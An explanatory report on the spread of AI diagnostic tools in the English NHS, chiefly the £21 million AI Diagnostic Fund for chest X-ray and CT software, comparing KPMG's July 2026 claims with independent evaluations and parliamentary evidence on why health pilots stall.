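# "Pilotitis" in the NHS and the 2026 effort to spread AI beyond pilots

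## What the July 2026 article claimed, and the terms it relies on

"Pilotitis" is an informal name for health services' habit of testing a new technology in one small trial after another without ever making it part of routine care. People have long complained about it in England's National Health Service (NHS). On 13 July 2026 the consulting firm KPMG published an article arguing that one NHS programme, the AI Diagnostic Fund, had broken the habit. NHS England, the national body that runs the service, announced the fund in 2023. The fund spent £21 million on artificial intelligence (AI) that helps clinicians read chest X-rays and chest CT scans.

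The article came out nine days after the NHS set out a £10 billion technology plan that included other kinds of AI tools. Global Government Forum's *UK National Health Service to use AI for faster care delivery* (2026) covered the plan at the time. KPMG does not mention the plan, and nothing the fund achieved resulted from it, though the two are easy to confuse.

A pilot here means a time-limited trial of a tool in a few places, usually with its own short-term funding. Pilots are a reasonable way to find out whether something works, but the trouble tends to start when they end. Lord Booth, a member of the House of Lords committee that questioned ministers on 7 July, spoke of a "valley of death" between trial and routine purchase, because hospitals can often afford to try a tool but have much less money to adopt it. The health minister Preet Kaur Gill told the same session, Science and Technology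 Committee's *Innovation in the NHS* (2026), that the government did not want "pilots that never spread". Other departments have the same difficulty. The Government Digital Service reviewed a year of AI projects across government, including the fund, in *What we learned from the Prime Minister’s AI Exemplars programme* (2026), and concluded that moving beyond pilots had been slow and had used a lot of resources.

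### The article and its figures

KPMG wrote *Healing 'pilotitis'* (2026), published by Civil Service World, a magazine for government officials. The word "pilotitis" appears only in the headline. The article accompanies an episode of "It's Personal", a podcast that KPMG and the magazine make together. The notes to the first episode, Civil Service World's *It's Personal*, describe the series as a "paid-for partnership". Its hosts are Jess Bowie, the magazine's editor-in-chief, and Jo Thomson, a KPMG partner. Their guest for the episode the article accompanies was Rob Dale, head of AI diagnostics at NHS England.

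Dale's figures, as KPMG reports them, are these:

- The £21 million fund reached 64 trusts, the organisations that run NHS hospitals, against an original target of 40 to 50.
- Clinicians have reviewed 3.2 million chest X-rays with the help of AI, which now supports a third of all chest X-rays in England.
- Abnormal cases wait about four days for a report, where they used to wait about eight.
- Across all cases the wait has fallen from five days to four.

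KPMG's *Rajvir Cheema*, a profile of one of its partners, shows that the firm also sells the NHS advice on digital technology. So the figures come from the official in charge of the work, through a firm that advises the same health service, and the article does not explain how any of them were produced. They are claims by an interested party, though none of this is a reason to think them false.

Most of the article is about why the programme worked. Dale said it was required from the start to benefit every region, including places whose hospitals could not have paid for the technology themselves. NHS England worked through imaging networks, groups of neighbouring trusts that already cooperated on scans, rather than just handing out money and checking back a year later. A senior national official was accountable for the whole programme. Trusts that were ahead had to share their paperwork and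 lessons with those behind, which KPMG calls a significant change of culture in a service where trusts have long kept to themselves. A trained clinician still reviews and reports on every image the software flags. NHS England also decided at the outset what it would measure, which was Dale's main advice to other parts of government.

Ramsay, Herbert and colleagues (2026) independently evaluated the fund's early stages between February and November 2024 in *Implementing artificial intelligence in chest diagnostics for lung disease*. They confirm that NHS England gave trusts a template of "benefits metrics" and required them to fill it in. But when the researchers examined the baseline figures, which are needed to compare results before and after the software arrived, only 8 of the 11 networks in their study had submitted any. They concluded that the limits on available data still needed attention.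 KPMG's statement that the NHS tracked its measures consistently across the country is therefore stronger than the early record supports, though the missing networks may have submitted their figures since.

NHS England let trusts decide how much to tell patients about the AI. Some have put up posters or run campaigns in the local media, and others mention the AI when they take the X-ray. Dale wanted the information always to be available to anyone who looked for it, but warned against AI becoming "its own cottage industry". He recalled patients who shrugged and said they had assumed hospitals were already using AI.

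### Who decides what in the English NHS

That sort of local discretion is normal, because each NHS trust is a separate legal body that has its own budget and signs its own contracts. NHS England can provide funding, attach conditions to it and press trusts to adopt software, but it cannot install software in a hospital just by deciding to.

Imaging networks sit between the two. The Cheshire and Merseyside network, in north-west England, covers 12 trusts serving 2.8 million people. Its programme manager, Thomas Hill, said in Convenzis' *Welcome to the 12th NHS Radiology Conference!* (2025) that it runs a shared dashboard of demand and waiting times and is moving the trusts' separate image archives to a common cloud store. A network cannot sign a contract on its members' behalf. The fund awarded this network up to £1.2 million for an X-ray tool in nine trusts, according to NHS Cheshire and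 Merseyside's *Diagnostic services in Cheshire and Merseyside win funding*, but each trust still had to adopt the tool itself.

Published counts of the trusts covered by the fund differ slightly. Ramsay and colleagues give 66, and *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* gives the total as 124 acute trusts in England. A minister's answer to Parliament, in Parallel Parliament's *Diagnosis*, gives 67 of 137 because it includes specialist trusts in the total. On either count, the fund covers about half the trusts that could have used it.

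The minister's answer also places them in "all seven regions of England". The KPMG article mistakenly says that the programme is having an effect in every region of the UK. The fund does not cover Scotland, Wales or Northern Ireland, which run their own health services.

NHS England's web page *AI Diagnostic Fund* gives 64 as the number of trusts that the 12 chosen networks will cover. *AI to speed up lung cancer diagnosis deployed in NHS hospitals*, in Clinical Services Journal, used the same figure when NHS England was allocating the money. KPMG uses it for trusts where AI is in everyday use. The two uses can both be right if every trust on the original list went on to use its software. But the earlier use suggests that the fund passed its target of 40 to 50 when NHS England picked the winning bids, which is a smaller achievement than getting the software into use.

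### From image to report

After a radiographer takes a chest X-ray, a radiologist (a doctor who specialises in imaging) or a radiographer with advanced training interprets it and writes a report for the doctor who requested it. The time between image and report is the turnaround time. The Royal Surrey hospital takes about 40,000 chest X-rays a year, and four advanced radiographers write roughly 95% of the reports, according to the Society of Radiographers' *How AI is revolutionising chest X-ray at the Royal Surrey*. If one of the four is ill or on leave, unreported images build up quickly.

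The software examines each image before a person does and marks what looks abnormal. A hospital can use these marks for prioritisation, which means moving suspicious images to the front of the queue. This changes only the order of the work. If the same staff work at the same speed, some patients get their reports sooner, others later, and the average wait stays roughly the same.

Dale's two turnaround figures do not quite fit that picture. If a quarter of the images were abnormal and the rest took four days both before and after, a fall from eight days to four among the abnormal ones would bring the overall average down from five to four, matching the reported figures. But nobody would wait longer in this case, and reordering a queue cannot shorten some waits without lengthening others. Something else must have helped, perhaps quicker reading, more staff or fewer incoming images. It is also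 odd that abnormal images now wait as long as the average image, since prioritisation is meant to make them wait less. Rounding may hide a difference, and KPMG does not state whether the figures are means or medians. Before-and-after figures cannot separate the software's effect from the effects of other changes in the same months.

### Spread, use and benefit

Most of the coverage in 2026 treated whether a tool had spread and whether it had made patients better off as the same question.

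Spread is the adoption of a tool by more organisations. Counting the trusts that have the money, or even the software, can overstate it, because a tool is live only when staff use it on real patients' images. In November 2024, well over a year after NHS England announced the fund, Ramsay and colleagues found a tool live in 24 of the 66 trusts.

Even trusts with live AI may use it on only some of their X-rays. If the fund's trusts are half of the total and take about half of England's chest X-rays, then AI support for a third of all chest X-rays in England amounts to about two in three of those taken at these trusts. Part of the shortfall may be trusts that spent their money on CT tools. Clinical Services Journal's *Significant breakthrough in UK's fight against lung cancer* gave an earlier forecast from a single supplier, Annalise.ai, which expected its product to cover 34.7% of England's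 chest X-rays from six of the 12 networks. That is about the same share as Dale now reports for the entire programme.

Whether AI counts as having left the pilot stage depends partly on who is describing it. KPMG writes that NHS England designed the fund from the outset to avoid small trials. The Nuffield Trust, a health research charity whose staff worked on the independent evaluation, wrote in *Mixed-method evaluation of implementing artificial intelligence in chest diagnostics for lung disease* (2024) that NHS England launched the fund "to pilot the use of AI", and used the phrase "pilot scheme" on its project page, *Using artificial intelligence in chest diagnostics for lung disease*. KPMG's description fits the scale better, because the fund covers half the country's hospital trusts. The Nuffield Trust's description has some merit on funding, because a central grant started the work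 and a trust has shown little about routine adoption until it pays from its own budget.

Patient benefit is harder to count. A patient benefits if the report comes sooner and leads to something useful, such as an earlier scan or earlier treatment, or if the person reading the X-ray catches a cancer that would otherwise have been missed. The number of X-rays the software has processed is not evidence that any of these things happened.

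### 3.2 million X-rays and 4 million patients

On 10 June 2026, a month before KPMG's article, ministers gave a larger number in the UK government's *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients*, stating that over 4 million patients had "received a faster lung cancer diagnosis or all-clear" thanks to AI. They also announced £20 million to take the X-ray tools to every trust in England by 2029.

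The two figures are hard to reconcile. Some people have more than one X-ray, so the number of patients should be lower than the number of images, but it is at least 800,000 higher. The order of publication doesn't explain the gap, because the smaller figure is the later one. Dale's episode is not yet listed in My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of the podcast The Civil Service World Podcast*, which runs to 12 June, so it came out after that date. He may have recorded it some months earlier, or used older data.

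A rough calculation suggests that 3.2 million is more plausible than 4 million. The government puts the national total at over 7 million chest X-rays a year, and a third of that is about 2.3 million. At that rate, the programme would need about 16 months to reach 3.2 million and more than 20 to reach 4 million. Twenty months before the June announcement was autumn 2024, when little more than a third of the trusts were live. The larger figure might include CT scans, AI that hospitals bought outside the fund, or everyone X-rayed at a hospital that has the tool. These are guesses, because neither KPMG nor the government explains the difference, and the GDS review gives only "millions of scans".

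The two claims also differ in wording, which matters more than the arithmetic. Dale counted X-rays that clinicians reviewed with AI support, which is a measure of use. Ministers used a similar number but claimed a benefit for every person counted. They also linked all the X-rays to lung cancer, although doctors order chest X-rays for many other reasons. The patient in the government's own announcement had sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease. For turnaround times, KPMG compares abnormal cases with abnormal cases. The government instead compares "an average of just 4 days" with eight days "for the most complex cases previously", which appears to set all current patients against only the slowest earlier ones. By Dale's figures, the like-for-like average across all cases fell by one day, and many of those 4 million people could have waited as long as before.

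## Why NHS technologies stayed in pilots before 2023

### Where the word came from

People were using the word "pilotitis" in British legislatures years before anyone applied it to AI. Kuipers, Humphreys and colleagues (2008) searched for the word online for *Collaborative review of pilot projects to inform policy*, an Australian paper on rural clinics. The first ten results included records from the House of Commons, the Scottish Parliament, the Welsh Assembly and the Australian Senate, all about health services. They conceded that the search was almost frivolous, but the records they cite still help date the word.

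The cited web address for the Scottish record points to September 2001, so it is the earliest use that can be dated. The Commons record belongs to a report on the NHS's national computer programme. MPs heard witnesses for it on 26 June 2006 and 7 March 2007, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *Twentieth Report*, so the word was probably in use in Westminster's debates about NHS technology by 2007.

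Kuipers and colleagues used "pilotitis" to mean the dissatisfaction of funders, officials and staff with isolated projects that may have worked but never changed the wider service. Later writers mostly use the word for the projects themselves.

The word "pilotitis" became common in writing about mobile phones and health in poorer countries. Between about 2005 and 2010, small projects multiplied in rich and poor countries, according to *Establishing Standards to Evaluate the Impact of Integrating Digital Health* (2018). Many set out only to show that an idea was feasible, and a system that copes with hundreds of users may not cope with millions. In Uganda, which became the standard example, about 23 of the country's 36 mobile-health projects from 2008 and 2009 never got past the pilot stage, according to *Scaling Up mHealth* (2013). *Scaling Up mHealth* also says that some 500 studies worldwide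 had taught researchers almost nothing about what worked.

In 2012 the Ugandan government ordered pilot health projects to stop, and used the pause to write technical standards and bring projects into line with its health strategy (*E-Learning for Medical Education in Sub-Saharan Africa and Low-Resource Settings*, 2019). *Beyond pilotitis* (Huang, Blaschke and Lucas, 2017) treats that order as the clearest sign of how frustrated people had become. *Ten lessons learnt* (2021), on a large phone-based health programme in India, defines pilotitis as small projects that never grow and "die the day the original funding runs out".

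England has the same problem with short-term funding, but nobody there is in a position to do what Uganda did. Hospitals, GP practices and regional bodies all start their own pilots. When MPs asked NHS England's national medical director, Claire Fuller, in February 2026 how many pilots the service was running, she could not give a number.

### What happens after a pilot works

Fuller was speaking at a Commons Health and Social Care Committee session on pilots, published as *NHS Pilots* (2026). None of the three projects that MPs examined in detail involved AI, which suggests that much of the problem has nothing to do with software.

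Pilot funding usually runs out before the evaluation is finished. NHS England paid for seven units where people with sickle cell disease, a painful inherited blood condition, can get treatment without going through an emergency department. John James, who runs the Sickle Cell Society, said that patients now got pain relief in about 15 minutes, against a national standard of 30. He estimated that the Lewisham unit saved about £800,000 and cost about £600,000. But the funding lasted two years, and the final evaluation was not due until the last quarter of 2026. In February, weeks before the funding ended, nobody could tell the nurses whether they would have jobs in April. Josh Fenton-Glynn, an MP, described a three-year mental health pilot that seemed to have spent its first year getting started and its third winding down, which left perhaps one year of normal operation to learn from.

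When national funding ends, a local body has to take over the bill. In England that is often an integrated care board, a regional body that plans and pays for health services. Jennifer Kilcoyne directs HOPE(S), a programme that helps autistic people and people with learning disabilities out of long-term isolation in hospital. An outside evaluation of 122 cases found that the isolation had ended in 68% of them, but national funding still stopped in March 2025. Kilcoyne's team held about 500 meetings with the boards, often meeting entirely different people the second time. Seven of the 11 boards in the Midlands were interested at first. That number fell to four after the government announced a reorganisation of the boards, and one eventually paid for part of the programme.

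A board or hospital may also pay for technology that saves money for another organisation. If a trust buys software that leaves a patient less disabled, the saving may go to the local council, which spends less on home care. Kathy McLean, who chairs three of the boards, told MPs that benefits can appear outside the NHS and that the service was not good at acknowledging them. Savings within a hospital may not produce cash to pay the supplier either, because when a shorter stay frees a bed, another patient fills it.

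Software adds further steps. Each trust makes its own checks on clinical safety and on information governance, the rules on who may see patients' records. Trusts store records and images in different systems, so engineers have to connect the software again at each site. In June 2026, Alec Price-Forbes, NHS England's national chief clinical information officer, told the Commons Business and Trade Committee that buying was fragmented and that individual organisations had trouble finding the skills for it (*Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, 2026).

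Hospitals often have good reason to doubt the results of a pilot run elsewhere. Kath Checkland, a professor of health policy at Manchester, said that a one-stop diabetes clinic that works in Sheffield would not have suited her old practice in the Derbyshire Dales, where patients do not want to travel to a central site. The Sheffield team had also evaluated its own clinic, because it could not pay for an outside evaluation. A cautious hospital will tend to run its own trial, so one successful pilot can lead to another.

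Fuller agreed that the NHS had to "stop relying on pots of money". The government's ten-year health plan proposed that boards set aside 3% of their budgets for innovation, but she said they were not yet doing so. Three weeks later the Health and Social Care Committee wrote to the Treasury about funding innovation over several years (*Correspondence to the Treasury*, 2026).

### The NASSS framework

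Trisha Greenhalgh of the University of Oxford and her colleagues published a fuller account of these failures in *Beyond Adoption* in 2017. Their framework is called NASSS, for non-adoption, abandonment, and challenges to scale-up, spread and sustainability. They reviewed 28 earlier frameworks and followed six non-AI technology programmes, including video consultations, pendant alarms and satellite trackers for people with cognitive impairment.

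The researchers sorted the difficulties into seven domains and graded each one as simple, complicated or complex. Simple difficulties are predictable and have few parts. Complicated difficulties have many interacting parts, but a team can still plan for them. Complex difficulties keep changing and can't be broken down and solved piece by piece. Programmes with mostly complicated difficulties were hard but possible to establish. Those with complex difficulties in several domains rarely, if ever, became routine.

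To see how the domains work, suppose a tool marks possible wrist fractures on X-rays in emergency departments. It does well in a pilot at one hospital, and a second hospital 15 miles away then tries it.

| Domain | What it covers | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | How varied and predictable the illness is | Most patients are young and have clean breaks | Many patients are old, with previous fractures and metal plates that confuse the software |
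| Technology | How the tool works, what it needs and who supplies it | The supplier's engineers connect it to a modern image archive | The archive is old and needs a new connection |
| Value proposition | Whether the tool is worth having, for its maker and for its users | Nobody checks X-rays at night, so doctors miss fractures; a grant pays | A radiographer already checks every image the same day; the hospital must pay full price |
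| Adopters | Whether staff, patients and carers will accept it | An enthusiastic consultant trains colleagues | Junior doctors rotate every few months and nobody trains them |
| Organisation | Whether the hospital has the capacity and will to change | The research office handles the approvals | The IT team is busy replacing the patient record system |
| Wider system | Policy, regulation, professional rules and payment | A trial needs no national recommendation | The finance director wants one before buying, and none exists |
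| Embedding over time | Whether the tool and the service can keep adapting to each other | The supplier adjusts the settings every month | False alarms build up and doctors stop looking at the marks |

The second hospital's problems are ordinary, and a determined manager could probably solve any one of them, but together they are likely to stop the hospital from adopting the technology. The first hospital succeeded largely because its pilot came with a grant, engineers and an enthusiastic consultant, whereas the second received only the software.

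The last domain is easy to neglect because a trust can report a tool as adopted as soon as it is switched on. Huang and colleagues distinguish adoption from acceptance. Staff can hardly refuse to adopt a system that a government imposes, but acceptance comes when they use it routinely. In the example, the second hospital could have adopted the wrist tool without its doctors accepting it.

The framework is more useful for sorting obstacles than for ranking them. A manager who filled in the table for the second hospital would know what was wrong, but not whether a new connection to the archive would be enough to save the project.

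### What became of the companies with national funding

*Beyond the pilot phase* (Patil and Stavropoulou, 2026) is based on interviews with 18 people from 11 AI suppliers. Patil conducted the interviews, which lasted about 40 minutes each, between July 2024 and February 2025 as part of a master's project. All 11 companies had won money from one of two national schemes to test their products in the NHS. The researchers found participants through personal contacts, introductions and LinkedIn, then grouped their answers into themes. Five of the products were diagnostic tools, and the others helped with administration, clinical decisions or monitoring.

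Patil and Stavropoulou identify the schemes only as A and B. Both provided funding in phases, first for feasibility studies and then for larger tests, evaluation and help with implementation. Scheme A, which funded its companies in 2020, was meant to produce the evidence for a national roll-out. It closely resembles the AI in Health and Care Award, which opened that year with phases from feasibility to first use in the NHS, though the researchers do not confirm that they are the same scheme. Scheme B made its awards between 2021 and 2023.

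The NHS AI Lab, the national programme for health AI, began in 2019. Price-Forbes told MPs that it had about £140 million and closed in 2025. He said it had sped up work with small companies, but did not say how many of the tools it supported were still in use.

By the time of the interviews, every project under scheme A had finished and none had a plan for national roll-out. Two of the six companies had left the UK market. The chief operating officer of one said the company "simply shut it down and moved on" to the United States, where customers paid more. Three others were still talking to the NHS but had neither new funding nor a clear strategy, and one of these expected to be in serious trouble within six to nine months. The paper does not report what happened to the sixth. Under scheme B, three early-stage companies had finished one phase and were waiting to start the next.

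One company had understood at the outset that success would lead to a tariff, a standard NHS payment that would let any hospital buy its product, but no tariff appeared. Another found that its funders were supportive but had no power over the people who decided what the NHS would buy. It took nearly a year to sign up its first hospital. Many of the hospitals wanted a research project and were in no position to become customers, and some objected when they saw what the service would cost them after the grant ended.

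Data protection approvals were also slow. One company working with five trusts had to deal with a separate team in each. There was still reason for the checks. Another company said that hospitals were sending it three times as much patient data as they should have, because they had little idea what they were sharing.

The worst disappointment was over evidence. Outside evaluators assessed every project, partly to inform the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on what to use. One interviewee was still waiting for a NICE evaluation five years on. Another said evaluators had discarded much of the company's data and still had not published their report more than a year after the work ended. A third company delivered what it had promised, but was then told that decision-makers wanted a randomised controlled trial, which assigns the tool to patients or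 hospitals at random.

Although that company understandably felt cheated, a pilot can end with too little evidence to justify wide use. The scheme existed because these products were legal to sell but did not yet have that evidence. The failure was that nobody had decided at the start what evidence would be enough.

Central help made a difference when it came. Halfway through one project, the national funder realised it would have to answer for the results and began supporting the hospitals directly. The time needed to bring in a new site fell from several months to a few weeks. Interviewees also valued the publicity and said staff had become much more comfortable with AI.

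These accounts all come from the sellers. Patil and Stavropoulou did not interview hospitals, funders or evaluators, and a company whose product disappointed has an incentive to blame the buyer. About half of the quotations come from three employees of one company, which was one of the two that left. Covid also disrupted most of the projects. Still, the complaints about short funding and separate approvals match what witnesses told the Health and Social Care Committee about projects that involved no software, and the chest X-ray programme ran into several of the same obstacles.

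### The stroke software that did spread

Price-Forbes told the Business and Trade Committee that the NHS had "one AI solution that has been scaled across the NHS", software from the Oxford company Brainomix that all 100 stroke units in the country now have.

*Adoption, orchestration, and deployment of artificial intelligence within the National Health Service* (2024) describes the Brainomix software, which automatically processes CT and MRI brain scans and alerts doctors to patients who might benefit from a thrombectomy. Most strokes happen when a clot blocks an artery in the brain. If the artery is large, specialists can sometimes perform a thrombectomy, pulling the clot out through a tube that they thread up from the groin. The procedure works best when done quickly.

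Price-Forbes did not explain why this tool spread when so many others stalled, but there are several likely reasons. Many patients arrive at a local hospital that cannot do a thrombectomy, so its doctors have to spot the blockage and send the patient on to a specialist centre. Delay harms patients, and the software helps with a decision that doctors must make within minutes. There were also only about 100 units to persuade. Brainomix had national money too, from an AI in Health and Care Award it won in 2020. Hospitals were already under pressure to do more thrombectomies, because the NHS long-term plan of 2019 had promised a tenfold rise in the share of stroke patients who get one.

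That last reason also makes the software's effect hard to measure. Price-Forbes told MPs that the software had doubled the number of patients receiving thrombectomies and was tripling the number who could live independently afterwards. He mentioned studies covering nearly half a million people. But thrombectomies would probably have increased in those years with or without AI, because the NHS was trying to increase them. His spoken figures also need some care, because he referred to 600,000 strokes a year, around six times the usual estimate for the UK.

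The published studies support narrower claims. In *Artificial intelligence assisted detection of large vessel occlusion on CT angiography* (2025), 21 NHS clinicians read 20 scans, half of which showed a blocked large artery. Each clinician read some scans with Brainomix's software and some without, then swapped after more than two weeks. With the software they found blockages more accurately, more quickly and with more confidence, but their diagnoses did not change significantly. Because the study used old scans, it could not show whether any patient did better.

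The clearest figures on speed in a working hospital come from Sweden. *Implementation of an AI-supported decision-making tool in a high-volume stroke system* (2026) covers 970 thrombectomy patients treated at one university hospital between 2021 and 2024. The typical time from the first scan to the start of the procedure fell from 47 minutes before the software was introduced to 36 while staff were learning to use it, and then to 35. Saving twelve minutes matters in a stroke, but this is a before-and-after comparison, so the software may not account for all of the gain.

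Nagaratnam, Neuhaus and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence-based decision support software*, made a similar comparison at one English hospital. They considered the software the only significant change to its stroke service. But the hospital started using it on 1 March 2020, so the "after" period began just as covid was disrupting hospitals. Some of the researchers also worked for Brainomix.

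So the stroke software has certainly spread, and it probably saves time. How many people it has spared from disability is much less certain.

### The case for running pilots

A pilot that ends without spreading is not always a failure, because a small trial is sometimes the cheapest way to find out that a tool is no good. In *Whitehall and AI*, a 2024 Institute for Government commentary on AI in central government, Aiyar-Majeed and Gill argue that some pilots are bound to fail and that ministers and officials should tolerate this. They complained that nobody had agreed a consistent measure of success, or who would decide which tools to keep.

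A careful pilot can also show that an apparent success is not real. Checkland gave MPs the example of regression to the mean. Managers often try a new idea where results are unusually bad, and such results tend to improve by themselves, so without a fair comparison the new idea gets the credit. Fuller said she had been wrong to believe that looking for high blood pressure in more places, including dental surgeries, would be good value. Trials showed that the NHS could find more cases by spending the money in other ways.

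Pilots do sometimes lead to national use. The NHS first tried a home test for signs of bowel cancer at eight sites that had the staff and the will to make it work, then extended it across the country. Fuller said the test had found 600 more cancers.

Rolling out a technology nationally too early can cost far more than a wasted pilot. In 2006 and 2007, when "pilotitis" appeared in the Commons record, MPs were examining the National Programme for IT, an attempt to give the whole NHS the same kind of electronic care records. In the Public Accounts Committee's *MPs report on the National Programme for IT in the NHS* (2011), the committee's chair, Margaret Hodge, called this one-size-fits-all approach a "massive risk" that had proved unworkable.

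China built a national system for reporting infectious diseases after the SARS outbreak of 2002–03 and had it running in 68,000 facilities by the end of 2010. Huang and colleagues count it as a success, but it did not connect to hospital records, so doctors had to supply the same information twice. When the authorities added a tuberculosis system, they kept paper records alongside it from 2005 to 2008 to check that it was reliable.

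The argument for pilots depends on someone waiting for the results, and Checkland said the NHS was not very good at this. She had led the outside evaluation of the "vanguards", a large programme to join up local services. The sites began with their own objectives, but in the second year they were told they would lose money unless they cut emergency admissions, which many had never set out to do. When her team looked again three to five years after the programme ended, results in some areas were still improving.

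## How the AI Diagnostic Fund reached 64 trusts, 2023 to 2026

Steve Barclay, then the health secretary, announced the AI Diagnostic Fund in June 2023. It paid for hospitals to buy and install AI products, whereas earlier national schemes such as the AI in Health and Care Award had paid for testing them. Radiologists had been asking for such funding. Katharine Halliday, who led the Royal College of Radiologists, said in the college's *RCR response to the announcement of an AI Diagnostics Fund* that funding had been a major barrier to using diagnostic AI.

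Digital Health's *AI Diagnostic Fund worth £21m to be shared by 64 NHS trusts* (2023) reported that by the start of November the government was dividing the £21 million among 64 trusts. The trusts belonged to 12 imaging networks and would receive an average of about £330,000 each. Clinical Services Journal reported that hospitals would begin using the software that winter to ease pressure on the NHS. The Society of Radiographers' *AI investment worth £21m to speed up lung cancer diagnosis* (2023) gave the deadline as the end of the year. The society, which had been helping with the preparations, referred to an "ambitious timescale".

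The best record of what happened next is *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*, which Angus Ramsay of University College London and his colleagues published in September 2025. Between March and September 2024 they carried out 51 interviews with NHS staff and AI suppliers, observed 57 meetings and other activities, and analysed 166 documents. Ten of the 12 networks took part. The researchers studied three closely, including two trusts in each, and the other seven only at network level. Their longer 2026 report adds detail from the same fieldwork.

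Two networks stayed out of the study. One had joined the programme late and the other was having serious trouble with its software, so the researchers probably missed some of the worst problems. They interviewed no patients and only a few people in each organisation, most of them closely involved in the work. One researcher declared a seat on an NHS England oversight committee for AI deployment, and another declared shares in a medical AI company. The programme's delays caused the largest gap, because most of the hospitals had not started using the software when the fieldwork ended. The study is good evidence on how trusts bought and installed AI, but it shows very little about what the AI did for patients.

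### A year behind the plan

NHS England expected the networks to choose suppliers in October 2023, sign contracts in November and have the software in use in December. Ministers allocated the money only on 30 October, which left about a month for contracts and another for installation. The three networks that the researchers followed closely took much longer.

| | Contracts signed | Software live |
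|---|---|---|
| NHS England's plan | November 2023 | From December 2023 |
| Network 1 | March 2024 | September to December 2024 |
| Network 2 | May 2024 | July to December 2024 |
| Network 3 | September 2024 | January 2025 |

Contracts were signed four to ten months late, according to Digital Health's *It’s harder than expected to implement AI in the NHS, finds study* (2025). An early contract did not guarantee an early start. The plan allowed one month between signing and getting the first hospital live, but the network that signed in March took six months and the one that signed in May took two.

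The programme's first trusts went live in April or May 2024 (the researchers' two publications differ by a month). Twenty-four trusts were live by November 2024, and 43 by June 2025, about 18 months after the planned start. That was within the fund's original target of 40 to 50 trusts. The other 23 trusts were still not using the software on patients.

KPMG's figure of 64 trusts in July 2026 is believable given the earlier pace of the rollout. Another 19 trusts went live between November 2024 and June 2025, or two to three a month. At that rate, the remaining 23 would have gone live by about March 2026.

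The meaning of the 64 is less clear, because the fund covered 66 trusts by then. Two had joined after the October 2023 announcement, the health department said in an answer to Parliament reproduced by Parallel Parliament. At the time of that answer, 63 of the 66 had received their money. KPMG's figure could mean that all but two of the funded trusts were live, or it could be the original 2023 total.

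At least one trust had to stop using its AI tool after the supplier went bankrupt, Chris Sherlaw-Johnson, one of the evaluators, said in the Nuffield Trust's *Evaluation of AI in chest diagnostics* (2026). The 64 may include that trust if it counts every trust the fund ever reached.

A trust can also be live for only some of its patients. The Royal Surrey hospital began using the software in September 2024 for patients referred by GPs. It extended the software to its emergency department on 11 March 2025, according to the Society of Radiographers. A count of live trusts would have included the hospital throughout those six months.

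### Choosing a supplier

Each network ran its own competition, and every trust in the network would have to use the winner's software. Before bidding, a supplier had to join a national purchasing system, which meant providing evidence that it met the rules on medical devices, data protection and cyber security. Suppliers then chose which networks to bid to, and each network received between four and nine bids.

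Panels of local staff judged the bids. The panels typically included radiologists, radiographers, chest doctors and IT specialists, and some also had people from finance or procurement. Members scored the bids separately, then met to agree on a winner. Quality counted for 40% to 80% of the marks, depending on the network, and price for 20% to 50%. In most networks the winning bid ranked first on quality but lower on price. One winning bid ranked seventh on price.

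Some panel members doubted that they could tell the products apart. Suppliers sent so much technical documentation that it was easy to miss something important. They also did little to tailor their bids, and a network that had described its IT systems in the specification might receive a diagram of how the software would connect to another organisation's systems. Some networks coped by asking each member to score only the questions in their own field. Panel members thought it would have helped to see the software working on their own hospital's systems, but some networks chose from documents alone.

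Some trusts already worked with an AI supplier, and their clinicians preferred a company they knew, which complicated the choice. Separate scoring against fixed criteria helped the panels choose for the whole network. The criteria had to include equality and inclusion, but interviewees said this rarely changed the result, and some saw it as box-ticking.

Sixteen suppliers bid to the ten networks in the study. One won six networks, another won three, and the tenth network was still choosing. The researchers do not name the companies. The supplier with six networks is probably Annalise.ai, because Hughes (2024), in *AI chest X-ray tool made available to radiologists*, listed six networks that had chosen it, including Greater Manchester and the East Midlands. The company said these covered more than 40 trusts, which would be over 60% of the programme. Hospitals using the same product can learn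 from each other more easily, but one company's failure could affect dozens of them.

The ten networks received an average of 6.6 bids each, so they must have turned down more than 50. Every network then heard from unsuccessful suppliers. Some only wanted feedback to improve their next bid, but others disputed the decision, alleged bias or brought legal challenges. Several network staff had never dealt with such disputes, and thought that AI might be a more commercial field than they were used to. NHS England's team gave advice at weekly national meetings but left networks and trusts to handle the disputes with their own lawyers.

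Once a network had chosen a supplier, it still could not sign a contract for its members. Some networks named a lead trust to handle the contract, and the other trusts agreed in a memorandum to adopt it. In other networks, every trust completed its own contract. These arrangements added several weeks.

### Installing and testing the software

The software had to work with two systems in each hospital. One stores the images, and the other manages the radiology department's requests, work lists and reports. These systems differed from trust to trust, so engineers often had to redo the connection work.

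One network had already given all its trusts the same systems, so it could design the connection and the codes that move urgent images up the list just once. Another network took the chance to move its trusts to a common image archive during the programme. This should make the next AI tool easier to install, but it was a large job and delayed the current one. NHS England was also testing a shared platform, the AI Deployment Platform, in two imaging networks, although its web page describes that as a separate pilot.

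Each trust also had to approve the software. Staff listed the ways it might harm a patient, wrote procedures for using it and showed how it would protect patients' data. The same software raised much the same questions at every trust in a network, but trusts had their own forms and committees, and many would not or could not accept paperwork in another trust's format. Some committees met infrequently, so a project that was ready could still have to wait for a signature. One trust sped up approval by having its clinical safety officer join an extended project meeting and go through the list of hazards there.

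Repeating these checks was partly wasteful, but some local checking was necessary because trusts with different systems, staff and patients can have different hazards. In one trust, staff did not have individual access rights to the diagnostic system, so the trust could not limit the software to people who had completed the training. It decided to keep a formal log of who had been trained. Its staff recognised that this would be much harder to manage safely in an emergency department, where far more people use the system and staff change more often.

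Before going live, hospitals ran old images through the software to check that the results came back correctly. Some then used "shadow mode", in which the software analysed new images but nobody used its results to make decisions about patients. This let them find faults, such as lost or mislabelled results, without harming patients. Other hospitals let a few trained people try the software before the rest of the department.

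Training usually took place shortly before the start date so that people would remember it. In eight of the ten networks, the supplier trained a few "super users", who then taught their colleagues. Some staff still lacked confidence afterwards and wanted to practise on more cases. The training also did not address senior clinicians' concern about who would be accountable if the AI contributed to a missed diagnosis.

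The fund was intended to relieve overstretched radiology departments, but the researchers found that the pressures that had made AI attractive also slowed its introduction. Radiologists and IT staff, who had very little time to spare, first had to leave their normal work to score bids, attend safety meetings and test connections. The original timetable put much of this work in the winter, when hospitals are busiest.

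### What helped

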